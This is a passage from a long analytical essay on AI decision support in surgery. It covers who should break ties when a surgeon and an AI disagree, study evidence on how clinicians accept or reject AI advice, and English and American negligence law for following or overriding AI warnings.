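The tie-breaker could also be another AI. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2023) argue that patients should have a right to a second opinion on an AI diagnosis, though it need not come from a physician. In the example, a second system that is also 90% accurate can't do worse than the first if its errors are independent of the surgeon's. If it shares half of the first system's errors, it is right in 77% of disputes, which is better than a human colleague who shares half of the surgeon's errors. But two systems that receive only video both lack what the surgeon has felt and seen elsewhere, and neither can be held accountable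 to the patient. A participant in *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, an interview study, called a computer's output "just data" and said that a second opinion requires another person.

### Two votes to one in the clip case

Counting votes ignores how bad each mistake would be. In the clip case, injuring the duct is far worse than stopping unnecessarily, so two surgeons can outvote the AI and still be wrong to go ahead.

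The earlier figures for warnings show how this can happen. When the structure was the main bile duct in 0.5% of cases, the chance of real danger after a disputed warning was 1.4%. Suppose the colleague has the surgeon's sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 95%, and her errors are independent of the surgeon's once we know whether the anatomy is safe. If she also sees danger, the chance rises to about 17%. If she doesn't, it falls to about 0.45%. In the earlier example, a check was worthwhile if the chance of danger was above 1%, so her opinion would settle whether to do one.

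The result changes if the same illusion misleads both surgeons. Suppose the second surgeon misses 80% of the dangers that the first has missed. Her reassurance then lowers the chance of danger only from 1.4% to about 1.2%, so the first surgeon should still check, even though both think the structure is safe. This is a realistic concern because visual illusions probably cause most bile duct injuries, and a colleague at the same monitor sees the same picture.

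An X-ray of the ducts may therefore be a better tie-breaker here than a colleague. It adds a different kind of evidence instead of another look at the same image, and although it takes some time, so does finding a colleague. The colleague might be more useful for suggesting the X-ray or helping to interpret it.

### Keeping the colleague independent

The colleague should form a judgement before she hears who said what. If she knows that a respected surgeon is sure the duct is safe, she may be swayed to agree, and the surgeon's opinion would count twice. If she simply follows the AI, she is right in only 61% of disputes, and the hospital gains nothing by calling her.

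The second surgeon still needs the evidence. Kempt and Nagel say that a physician who asks for a second opinion should share everything relevant and not withhold anything to get the desired answer. They expect the other physician to take as much care as she would with an initial diagnosis. Sharing the evidence is easy in the planning variant, because the first surgeon can send the records and scans without the proposed treatment or the AI's score.

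In the clip case, the second surgeon's judgement can be only partly independent, because the clip applier around the structure shows what the operating surgeon believes. But the team can switch off the overlay and take the instrument out of view, and the operating surgeon can ask "What do you think this is?" instead of "This is the cystic duct, isn't it?" After the second surgeon has answered, the two surgeons can compare reasons and turn the overlay back on. This order lets them benefit from discussion without it influencing her initial judgement.

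The operating surgeon should also commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Kempt and Nagel worry that physicians will look at the machine's diagnosis first and fit their own to it. They suggest software that responds only after the physician has entered a diagnosis. Without this precaution, surgeons would disagree with the AI less often, but only because their opinions were no longer independent.

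The colleague should not be the surgeon's junior. A trainee may hesitate to contradict the person who teaches and assesses them, and may have learned to make many of the same errors. A trainee may also find it hard to reject the AI. A consultant surgeon interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* said that a junior doctor might not feel able to question an AI that gave a wrong answer confidently. Seventeen of the study's 22 participants were concerned about such errors. A trainee in the room should still speak up about a possible danger, but their agreement shouldn't count as the deciding vote.

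It would also help to assign the colleague by rota, because a surgeon who can choose may pick the person most likely to agree. A colleague who trained elsewhere would probably share fewer of the surgeon's errors.

### What is feasible before and during an operation

Before a planned operation there is usually time for a case conference or a formal second opinion. According to *Orthopedic surgeons’ and neurologists’ attitudes towards second opinions*, American programmes began in the 1970s to require second opinions as a condition of approving some planned operations. Such reviews substantially reduced the number of procedures. Germany's Second Opinion Directive is also meant to reduce unnecessary surgery. Physicians interviewed for *Physicians’ Perspectives on the Implementation of the Second Opinion Directive in Germany* generally liked the idea but described inconsistencies and practical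 barriers.

Second opinions on planned surgery can differ greatly from the original recommendation. The review *Second opinions for spinal surgery* describes one study in which the two opinions gave the same diagnosis for 53% of patients. They agreed on the need for surgery in only 143 of 425 patients, and on the particular operation in 66. In another study, the diagnoses matched in 96% of cases. *Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany* (Weyerstraß, Prediger and colleagues, 2020) also reports a high discrepancy between initial recommendations and second opinions.

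These results suggest that a second surgeon often does more than repeat the first surgeon's opinion. They don't show who was right, and patients who seek a second opinion may have unusually doubtful cases. The results also suggest that Pozzi and colleagues are right to expect further recommendations. In the spinal study with 425 patients, even when both surgeons favoured surgery, they recommended different operations more than half the time.

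For the woman in the planning variant, a second surgeon might notice a treatment that the first hadn't considered or a fact missing from the AI's data, but would be less useful for deciding whose risk estimate is correct. Surgeons' estimates were badly calibrated in some of the studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, and if surgeons tend to err in the same direction, a second one may only repeat the error.

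During an operation, the surgeon can call in a colleague who is free and close by. In the clip case, this keeps the patient under anaesthetic a few minutes longer, and the colleague can handle the tissue herself. At night in a small hospital, there may be nobody to call. In the bleeding variant, nobody can arrive in time for the decision, though a colleague might still help with what follows.

A colleague who is too far away to come to the operating room can watch by video, but she sees roughly what the AI sees. She can't pull on the duct, and she depends on the surgeon to move the camera. She can ask for another angle, though, which a reviewer of recorded video can't do.

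In the Tel Aviv study, three experts watching video split two to one in about a quarter of operations. In each split, two of the three possible pairs disagreed, so two experts picked at random from this panel would disagree in about 17% of operations. The choice of tie-breaker could therefore decide the outcome. The experts watched whole recordings without time pressure, so the study doesn't show how well experts would advise a surgeon waiting for an answer.

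### The breast-screening model

The established routine most similar to the rule of disagreement is in breast screening. In Germany, a second physician automatically checks the first physician's reading. Kempt and Nagel explain that doctors vary widely in how they read these images, that a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy or worse, and that a missed cancer delays treatment. Under their rule, an AI would do the second reading, and another physician would examine only the images on which the AI and the first physician disagreed.

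Screening offers nearly ideal conditions for arbitration. The physicians and the AI can all work from the same images, so nobody has a large advantage from knowing more about the case. The hospital can hide the earlier verdicts from the arbitrating physician and still show her all the images. The images don't change, so she can look at them the next day. Since screening already uses two readers, the AI can reduce the work.

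None of this holds during an operation. In the clip case, the evidence changes as the surgeon dissects, and some of it is available only to the person holding the instruments. The colleague arrives partway through and can see what the surgeon intends to do. Her visit is extra work, and the patient stays under anaesthetic until she finishes. After a wrong decision about a screening image, there is usually time for another test, but a surgeon who has cut the main bile duct can only repair it. Good results from breast screening would therefore support arbitration for measurements on preoperative scans much more than for a disputed duct.

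## How clinicians respond when an AI contradicts them

Giving the surgeon the final say protects patients from a faulty AI only if surgeons override it when it is wrong and accept its advice when it is right. In studies, mostly outside surgery, the same clinicians often rejected good advice and accepted bad advice.

### Four outcomes of a disagreement

He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, describe "appropriate reliance" as relying on an AI where it is at least as capable as oneself, and on oneself elsewhere. To measure this, a researcher has to record the person's answer before showing the AI's. If the two answers to a yes-or-no question differ, there are four possible outcomes:

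| | Person switches to the AI's answer | Person keeps their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong at first | Corrects an error | Refuses a correct AI |
| AI wrong, person right at first | Yields to a wrong AI | Resists a wrong AI |

Each row gives a ratio:

**Relative AI reliance = switches to a correct AI ÷ all disagreements in which the AI is right**

**Relative self-reliance = refusals of a wrong AI ÷ all disagreements in which the person is right**

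Someone who always defers to the AI scores 100% on the first ratio and 0% on the second, and someone who always overrules it scores the reverse. Someone who judged the AI's advice perfectly would score 100% on both.

In the earlier invented example, only the AI is right in 135 of 1,000 cases and only the surgeon is right in 85. Suppose the surgeon switches to the AI's answer in 54 of the 135 and holds firm in 68 of the 85. Relative AI reliance is then 40% and relative self-reliance is 80%. Both were right from the start in another 765 cases, so the surgeon ends up right in 887. That is more than the 850 the surgeon would get right alone, but fewer than the 900 from always following the AI. If the surgeon still held firm in 68 of the 85 cases, they would have to switch in at least 68 of the 135 to do better than the AI.

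The ratios also show whether a person can tell good advice from bad. This surgeon switches to the AI's answer in 40% of disputes when the AI is right and in 20% when it is wrong, so the decision to switch depends at least partly on something related to whether the AI is right. If the two rates were equal, the surgeon would be no better than chance at choosing when to switch.

Researchers often count yielding to a wrong AI as automation bias and refusing a correct one as algorithm aversion. This is a little harsh, because a surgeon who sensibly follows a reliable system will sometimes make errors as a result. Outcomes alone don't show whether a wrong choice was unreasonable.

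### Experiments with surgeons

*A Step Toward a Global Consensus on Gastric Cancer Resectability* (Gęca, Roviello and colleagues, 2025) studied whether AI advice changes surgeons' opinions about stomach cancer. Around the time of a European conference in October 2024, the researchers asked surgeons in a questionnaire when a tumour counts as resectable, meaning that surgery can usefully remove it. After 58 surgeons had answered, the researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-4o, showed the surgeons its answers, and invited them to answer again. Forty-eight did, knowing the advice came from an AI.

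The surgeons and the AI clearly disagreed on two questions, and on both the surgeons moved towards the AI. ChatGPT recommended waiting until the tumour had been removed before declaring whether the operation was meant to cure the patient. The share of surgeons who made this decision at the outset fell from 45.5% to 28.3%. The AI also opposed relaxing the criteria for surgery when a tumour had responded well to chemotherapy. Surgeons' support for cautiously reassessing those criteria during the operation fell from 35.7% to 16.7%.

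Among the other large changes, the share of surgeons who would inspect the lining of the abdomen during keyhole staging rose from 43.6% to 72.3%. Several shifts towards stricter limits on surgery could easily have been due to chance. Opinion hardly changed where most surgeons already agreed with the AI, such as on the difference between a tumour that a surgeon can physically remove and one whose removal could cure the patient.

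These results suggest that surgeons listen to an AI, but the evidence is weak. No comparison group answered twice without seeing the AI's answers, so some surgeons might have changed their minds anyway after time to reflect. On the question about reassessment, the number in favour fell from 20 to eight, but ten fewer surgeons answered the second time, so as few as two might have changed their minds. Gęca and colleagues also tested dozens of answers, so a few changes would probably appear significant by chance.

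More importantly, many of the questions had no agreed right answer. We can't tell whether a surgeon who switched was correcting an error or making one, so we can't calculate either ratio. Gęca and colleagues warn that strictly following the AI could deny potentially curative surgery to some borderline patients, since it can't consider a patient's frailty or motivation, or a hospital's expertise.

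A cardiac surgery study by Leon and colleagues comes closer to testing whether surgeons notice bad advice. They wrote 15 complex scenarios and had surgeons rate the answers of five language models on ten criteria, as described in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026). The best model, OpenAI's o1, had a median score of 0.896 out of 1, and the worst 0.521. Across the models, scores were high for understanding the scenario (0.920) but much lower for patient safety (0.507) and for avoiding invented facts (0.549), so an answer could show good understanding of the case and still recommend something unsafe.

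The surgeons then saw reference answers written by experts and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of all ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way. On the five most important criteria, they changed 10.16% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable. Leon and colleagues conclude that the main problem was surgeons accepting plausible but wrong reasoning.

This is probably right, since the surgeons' corrections were so lopsided. But the figures don't measure how often surgeons miss an AI's errors, because they are shares of all ratings, including ratings of good answers. The surgeons might also have deferred to the experts just as they had deferred to the AI. They were marking the AI's answers instead of defending their own, so the study measures how well surgeons check advice and is only weak evidence of how they behave in a dispute.

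Leivaditis and colleagues also describe a study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians assessed 200 cases of possible damage to a knee ligament. With an AI's help, their average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. Automation bias affected clinicians at every level of expertise and accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors. That amounts to fewer than two wrong diagnoses per 100, while the AI's help reduced errors by about nine per 100.

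### Correct advice that clinicians reject

The most useful figures for calculating both ratios come from endoscopy. In Barrett's oesophagus, acid reflux has changed the lining of the gullet, and early cancers there are easy to miss. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial in which 22 endoscopists judged videos of this condition. In half of their assessments, they first judged the video without AI, then saw it again with the AI's markings and could change their minds.

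Roser and colleagues report that examiners disregarded correct AI advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. But that is a share of all 1,034 decisions, including the many in which the examiner and the AI agreed from the start. The published counts allow a more revealing calculation:

| | All 22 examiners | 18 non-experts | 4 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, examiner wrong at first | 240 | 183 | 57 |
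| Switched to the correct answer | 86 (36%) | 70 (38%) | 16 (28%) |
| AI wrong, examiner right at first | 70 | 52 | 18 |
| Kept the correct answer | 50 (71%) | 37 (71%) | 13 (72%) |

When the AI was right and the examiner wrong, the examiner rejected the correction almost two times out of three. The AI was right in 77% of all disagreements, so these rejections left many errors uncorrected. Examiners' accuracy rose from 68.7% in their initial decisions to 74.5% in their final ones, but remained below the 85.1% the AI achieved alone.

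The examiners also had trouble telling when to switch. They switched in 36% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 29% of those where it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. The experts switched 28% of the time in both cases. This comparison is very rough, because there were only four experts and they were right in only 18 disagreements, but it gives no sign that experience helped them recognise the AI's errors.

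Experts started out slightly more accurate, at 71% compared with 68% for non-experts, but after seeing the AI's markings, non-experts reached 75% and experts 74%. The experts were more confident throughout, whether or not the AI was right. In later interviews, examiners often couldn't give a specific reason for ignoring the AI, and said its advice "did not feel right". Defenders of the surgeon's final say want to protect this kind of tacit judgement, but it didn't help the examiners in this experiment.

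These percentages shouldn't be read as predictions about surgeons. The trial used selected videos, slightly more than half of which showed cancer or its precursors, and participants couldn't move the endoscope for a better look. They also had no fear of liability, which might push a clinician either way.

Physicians can also fail to benefit from a good language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median reasoning score was 76% for those who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who couldn't, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggest that physicians might have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or asked the model poor questions, but they didn't test either explanation.

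### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Mammography provides the most striking evidence of automation bias. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

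| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The right-hand column is not an exact measure of their relative self-reliance, because they would have misjudged some of those mammograms without any suggestion. Assuming they would have rated these mammograms unaided as accurately as they rated the others, the very experienced radiologists kept a correct judgement a little over half the time, and the inexperienced ones about a quarter of the time.

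The Barrett's examiners resisted wrong advice much more often, possibly because they had already made a diagnosis without the AI. The tasks were also very different, and Dratsch's false suggestions came after a run of deliberately correct ones. Wrong suggestions were far more common than they would be from a good commercial system, which might make readers more suspicious in the experiment than in practice. But they may also have been less careful, because no patient could come to harm.

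Clinicians can also be misled when an AI fails to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without an AI's prompts. For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but the result is worrying for surgery. A surgeon who would have hesitated over a tubular structure might carry on because no red patch appeared. The hospital would have no record of a disagreement because the surgeon never voiced the doubt.

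Sánchez cites an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally in both cases. This suggests that replacing the AI with a respected colleague wouldn't remove the problem. It is another reason to ask a second surgeon for her opinion before she hears the first surgeon's.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

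One proposed remedy is to make clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The idea is that people who see a suggestion first anchor on it and adjust it instead of thinking the case through.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of AI errors on laypeople judging invented criminal cases. In the first experiment, 150 people read witness statements about three defendants and rated each one's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw a rating from a supposed AI, which was wrong about the third defendant. One group rated each defendant before seeing the AI's rating, and the other group did so after seeing it.

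In the case the AI got wrong, 66.2% of people who judged before seeing its rating were accurate, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the rating first. The first group then saw the wrong rating too, and had to confirm or modify it. Their accuracy fell to 43.2%, not significantly better than the other group's 34.2% at the same step. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine easier cases, had a similar result. People who judged first again made better initial judgements, but after seeing the AI's wrong ratings, only 31.3% of them and 29.5% of the other group got all three misleading cases right.

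Few people adopted the wrong rating outright. In the first experiment, ten of the 74 people who judged first did so and 32 gave the accurate answer, so the other 32 must have chosen "medium". The AI had made many of them unsure without convincing them that its rating was right.

This might be a failure in a jury, but whether it is one in a surgeon depends on which way the AI is wrong. In the clip case, a false warning that makes a confident surgeon doubt leads to a few minutes of checking, while a missing warning that weakens a justified worry could lead to the loss of the patient's bile duct.

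Surgeons interpreting tissue they have dissected themselves may behave differently from laypeople reading witness statements, but the Barrett's trial suggests that professionals have the same difficulty. Its examiners judged before seeing the AI's answer, and still gave up 29% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them. They also kept most of their wrong answers, possibly because committing to an answer makes people more reluctant to abandon it.

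Having the surgeon judge first is still worthwhile because it keeps their opinion independent of the AI's. It also lets the hospital calculate both ratios for its own surgeons, which it couldn't do from a net improvement like the one in the gallbladder navigation pilot. But the surgeon's initial answer is useful only if someone acts on it when it differs from the AI's. Agudo and colleagues similarly conclude that the human should judge first, the AI should give the second opinion, and a third party should examine any discrepancy.

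### Explanations

Explanations are supposed to show clinicians why an AI reached its answer, so that they can reject the answer when the reasons are bad. For images, a common explanation is a heatmap, which colours the areas that most influenced the output.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested AI heatmaps on 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students, who looked for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. They first gave their own answer, then saw a heatmap, and then saw the AI's diagnosis with a confidence percentage. The researchers deliberately used a poor AI, which was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

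On X-rays that showed an abnormality, participants' accuracy fell from about 66% to 58% after they saw the heatmap explaining the AI's diagnosis, then rose to 72% after they saw the diagnosis itself. When the AI was wrong, the heatmap and diagnosis together reduced the students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. Students also changed their minds more often than the radiographers. Many participants used a phone instead of a proper display, and each saw only three examinations, so the exact figures are uncertain.

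A heatmap might mislead because it shows which parts of the image influenced the software's output, but not whether the software interpreted them correctly. In the clip case, a surgeon might see the disputed structure highlighted and take this as a sign that the AI had identified the anatomy correctly. Sánchez adds that explanations produced after the fact only approximate the software's calculation, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output.

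Newer "agentic" AI systems can search guidelines, run calculations and inspect parts of an image while working on a case, and can display these steps. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians compared OpenAI's o3 with and without such tools. They preferred the agentic reasoning in 265 of 315 cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines.

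The agentic system's answer was correct in only 110 of those cases. So even if the physicians preferred its reasoning every time it was right, they also preferred it in at least 155 cases where it led to a wrong answer. Visible steps made the AI more convincing much more often than it was correct. The cases were difficult and the model dates from 2025, so these results aren't a fair measure of what current systems can do. But visible steps could also make a more accurate system persuasive when it is wrong.

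Yan and colleagues also asked the physicians to rank the final answers of three systems (the third was GPT-4o) by how willing they would be to adopt them. Of the agentic system's 205 wrong answers, the physicians ranked 49, or 23.9%, first. Yan and colleagues call this over-reliance, but the physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong, and random ranking would have put about a third of these wrong answers first. The physicians also ranked 105 of the agentic system's 110 correct answers first, so they were quite good at picking out a correct answer when they could compare it with others. This is encouraging for planning tools that offer several options, but it doesn't show whether a physician who had already chosen a treatment would give it up.

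### Confidence scores, training and filtering

Surgeons could in principle use a confidence score to judge when to be sceptical of the AI. Roser and colleagues recommend that systems display one, though they didn't test it. They did find that the AI's marking of an area had been stable in 82.2% of cases where examiners used its advice to correct an error, compared with 37.5% of cases where they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Surgeons may therefore have reason to give a flickering mark less weight than a steady one.

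A confidence percentage can be misleading, however. Rainey and colleagues publish four examples of their AI's scores. Two correct diagnoses scored 83.6% and 97.0%, and two wrong ones scored 65.2% and 99.3%, so the highest score went to a wrong diagnosis. Their participants saw the score and the diagnosis together, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of the score alone. A score helps only if it is well calibrated for the hospital's own patients.

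Training people to expect errors can make them too sceptical of an AI. Gaole He and colleagues asked 234 people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Some first practised on eight reviews, half of which the AI got wrong, looking for faults in its advice and in the words it highlighted as its reasons. The exercise was meant to teach them when to trust the AI, but they ended up underestimating it and relying on it less. A hospital that trains surgeons only on an overlay's most dramatic failures might get the same result. A realistic mixture of successes and errors would probably work better.

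General education about AI doesn't fully protect clinicians from bad advice either. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received language-model advice with serious errors planted in it reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm from the errors.

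Another option is to withhold the advice most likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues estimated that hiding such outputs could reduce automation bias in their knee study by 41.7%. This is attractive because it wouldn't require clinicians to get better at detecting errors. But a surgeon who sees no red patch would need to know whether the AI classified the area as safe or the software hid its output. Otherwise, the lack of a warning would mislead surgeons as it did the breast-screening readers.

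### Relying on the surgeon to catch the AI's errors

Many of the official texts described earlier depend on a person noticing when an AI is wrong. In the invented example of 20,000 surgical cases, for instance, the surgeon disagreed with 2,075 of the AI's warnings. The danger was real in 270 of these and absent in 1,805.

The Barrett's examiners gave way to the AI in 36% of disputes when it was right and 29% when it was wrong. If surgeons responded to these warnings at the same rates, they would stop for about 97 of the 270 real dangers and about 516 of the false alarms. That is 5.3 unnecessary stops for each necessary one, compared with 6.7 if they stopped at every warning. Letting the surgeons choose would make the stops only slightly better targeted, and they would carry on in the other 173 dangerous cases.

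Real surgeons might choose better, because they can handle the tissue and look from another angle. In the earlier experiment with overlays on recorded operations, assessors judged most of the surgeons' changed answers to be safer, which is mildly encouraging. But surgeons could choose worse when they are tired or the patient is bleeding. To justify a rule that lets surgeons dismiss warnings at will, a hospital would need evidence that their two ratios are much better than those of the Barrett's examiners.

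Using the AI could also make surgeons worse at catching errors. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose hospitals had introduced AI to help find polyps. In colonoscopies done without the AI, they found at least one precancerous polyp in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4% in the three months after. Differences between the patients or the seasons might explain some of this fall, and the study doesn't show that it lasts. Still, the study is direct evidence for the loss of skill that surgeons worry about.

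The surgeon remains a good safeguard against obvious faults, such as a smeared lens or an overlay that has drifted away from the tissue. The experiments give much less reason to trust a surgeon's unaided judgement about whether a plausible warning is false. In the clip case, the surgeon making that judgement is also the person whose reading of the anatomy is in dispute. A rule can avoid relying on that judgement by requiring a check, such as an X-ray of the ducts, whenever the surgeon and the AI disagree. This works only if the team can see the disagreement, so a worried surgeon needs to speak up even when the screen shows no warning.

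## Liability for following or rejecting the advice

Suppose the surgeon in the clip case overrides the warning and cuts the main bile duct. The patient may sue, but the mistake does not necessarily mean the surgeon was negligent. The patient has to prove that the surgeon owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and injured her as a result. Nobody is likely to dispute the duty, so the hard question is usually what a reasonable surgeon would have done about the red patch.

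### Who bears the loss

A warning can be right or wrong, and the surgeon can follow or reject it. In the clip case this gives four outcomes:

| | Surgeon stops and checks | Surgeon clips and cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Warning right | The check reveals the main duct. The patient spends a few more minutes under anaesthetic. | The patient loses her bile duct. The surgeon or hospital pays only if she can prove negligence. |
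| Warning wrong | The patient and the team lose a few minutes. | Nobody loses anything. |

Only a surgeon who rejects a correct warning is likely to face a claim. Surgeons therefore have a selfish reason to obey warnings, even ones that are nearly always false. In the clip case, this mostly benefits the patient. In the bleeding variant, it could make a surgeon hesitate when hesitating is the more dangerous choice. In the planning variant, if the surgeon wrongly follows the advice not to operate, the woman keeps having attacks, and she would probably find it harder to prove negligence than a patient injured in surgery would.

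The AI can also be wrong by failing to warn. If a worried surgeon is reassured by the lack of a warning and cuts the main duct, the patient might blame the surgeon for trusting the software, the hospital for installing it, or the manufacturer for its error. How a court would divide the loss among them is much less certain.

### Bolam, Bolitho and the American standard

Berz uses two cases to explain the English law, one of which is *Bolam* (1957). A patient was given electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or physical restraint and was severely hurt by the convulsions. Doctors disagreed at the time about whether these precautions were necessary, and the defendants were not found negligent. Under the resulting test, a doctor who follows a practice accepted by a responsible body of medical opinion is not negligent, even if other doctors would have acted differently.

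*Bolitho* (1997) added that expert opinion supporting a doctor's conduct must have a logical and defensible basis. Experts can't protect a colleague just by testifying that they would have done the same, because the court can ask whether they weighed the risks against the benefits. English courts have used this power to question doctors who didn't use an available diagnostic technology when there was a small chance of serious harm.

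A surgeon who had achieved the critical view of safety before clipping could probably find responsible surgeons to support the decision, especially while few hospitals use these overlays. The surgeon is more vulnerable under *Bolitho*, because the patient can ask what logic justified skipping a check that takes a few minutes when the possible harm was so severe.

The American judge Learned Hand expressed this kind of comparison as a formula, which Berz cites. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

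***B* < *P* × *L***

Here *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the harm. If *B* is 1 and *L* is 100, as in the earlier invented example, and *P* is 1.4% after a disputed warning, then *P* × *L* is 1.4. This is greater than *B*, so skipping the check would be negligent, even though about 70 such warnings are false for every one that is real.

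English courts weigh these factors by judgement rather than calculation. Berz also objects that nobody can supply the numbers when the AI is opaque. This is often true, but a hospital could estimate *P* without understanding the software, from records of what surgeons found when they checked earlier disputed warnings.

In the United States, the traditional standard is based on custom. A physician must use the skill and knowledge that other physicians normally have (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*). Some jurisdictions now judge physicians by what a reasonable physician would have done. Under either standard, each side usually hires its own medical experts, and a lay jury decides between them. German judges rely more on independent experts appointed by the court, so a German surgeon's liability may depend largely on another doctor's opinion.

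### When a duty to follow the AI could arise

Berz argues that an AI's better average record does not by itself create a duty to follow it, because negligence depends on what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on in the circumstances. To prove a doctor negligent for not deferring, a claimant would have to show that the AI's superiority was decisive for this patient and this doctor, which is rarely possible.

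She argues that a clinician can have a duty to follow an AI's advice only if the hospital may lawfully use the tool and the clinician is using it for an approved purpose on a suitable patient. An authoritative body must also have endorsed the tool, because individual clinicians can't be expected to vet complex software. Her main example is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), whose clinical guidance English courts already use as evidence of reasonable practice. Finally, the clinician must be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the tool gave this particular recommendation.

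Even when all of these conditions hold, departing from the advice isn't automatically negligent, but the clinician has to give a reasoned explanation, for example that the patient has a condition the tool handles badly. Berz says "mere unease" doesn't justify declining to use an endorsed tool. If the same applies to rejecting its output, the endoscopists who ignored correct advice because it "did not feel right" would have a weak defence.

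Following an endorsed tool normally counts as reasonable practice, but a clinician who follows it blindly can still be negligent. In Berz's example, a tool fails to flag a brain tumour and the doctor therefore investigates no further. The doctor might be liable if other evidence pointed to a tumour, or if the manual said the tool was unreliable for such patients. Similarly, a surgeon who felt something wrong with the duct couldn't rely on the clear screen as a complete defence.

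Berz concludes that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations. The gallbladder overlays described earlier would not meet her conditions for such a duty, since none has been shown to reduce injuries and they usually mark an area in red without giving reasons. However, a surgeon may still have a duty to check the marked area. Surgeons should confirm doubtful anatomy whatever raised the doubt, and a warning with a known record can be a reason for doubt.

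Two parts of her argument seem questionable. She says that English law holds doctors to an objective standard, so courts need not adjust the duty of care to each defendant's experience. But she also wants the AI compared with the individual clinician. This makes sense for a surgeon who is better than the AI, though it would be odd if the law required less deference from a worse-than-average surgeon than from an ordinary one.

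The other problem is her requirement that the AI's output be interpretable. An anaesthetist who ignored a falling oxygen reading could hardly object that it came without an explanation. Berz could reply that anaesthetists know how these monitors work and when they fail, but that general knowledge doesn't explain a particular reading. She suggests using heatmaps to make outputs interpretable, though she admits that such tools don't always help. In the X-ray experiment described earlier, a heatmap made participants less accurate on abnormal images. An AI's good record in disputed cases might be a better basis for a duty to respond than a poor explanation.

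### Population statistics and proof about one patient

Berz uses *XYZ v Schering*, a case about oral contraceptives and cardiovascular injury, to illustrate the gap between statistics and proof. The court considered whether the claimants could prove causation by showing that the pills had at least doubled the risk.

This threshold follows from the civil standard of proof, which requires a claimant to show that her version is more likely than not. If 1 in 1,000 women would have a blood clot without the pill and 2 in 1,000 have one on it, half the clots among users would have happened anyway, so the chance that the pill caused any particular clot is 50%. If the pill multiplies the risk by *r*, the chance is 1 − 1/*r*, which is more than 50% only when *r* is greater than 2. Berz adds that this reasoning needs sound and complete data, and that courts have been reluctant to accept such probabilities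 in place of direct proof.

A similar calculation applies if the surgeon never turned the overlay on. The patient would have to show that the AI would more likely than not have prevented her injury. That looks likely if it catches 90% of the dangers that surgeons miss, but a rate of 50% would not be enough. Either figure would come from other patients, and the illusion that misled her surgeon might have caused the software to err too.

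Most of this difficulty disappears in the clip case because the warning appeared and the structure was the main duct. The patient only has to show that a proper check would have identified the duct. The surgeon could still argue that ignoring the warning was reasonable given how often such warnings are false. That argument also relies on population statistics, and it would be unfair to let the surgeon use them but not the patient.

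### Missing records

A court can assess the surgeon's decision only if it knows what was on the screen. Berz argues that if a hospital had a duty to keep this information and failed to, the court may draw conclusions against the hospital.

She relies on two English cases. In *Keefe*, an employer had not carried out required noise measurements, so the court viewed the claimant's evidence more favourably and the employer's more sceptically. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, a call log was missing, but nobody had a duty to keep it, and the court refused to draw the conclusion the claimant wanted. The patient still has to prove her case, but a defendant who used a black-box system may not be allowed to use its opacity as a defence.

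The EU AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months, though this won't apply to medical devices before August 2028. Six months seems short, since a narrowed bile duct can cause problems for years and a patient may not sue until after the six months have passed. Berz also wants clinicians to record how they weighed the AI's advice.

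For the clip case, a useful record would include the video with the overlay as the surgeon saw it, the software version, the warning threshold, and what the surgeon said the structure was before the overlay appeared. The plain video wouldn't be enough, because a later version of the software might colour it differently. The surgeon could give the reason for going ahead in one spoken sentence, such as "X-ray shows the cystic duct, continuing". This would protect a careful surgeon as well as the patient.

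### Advice given during an operation

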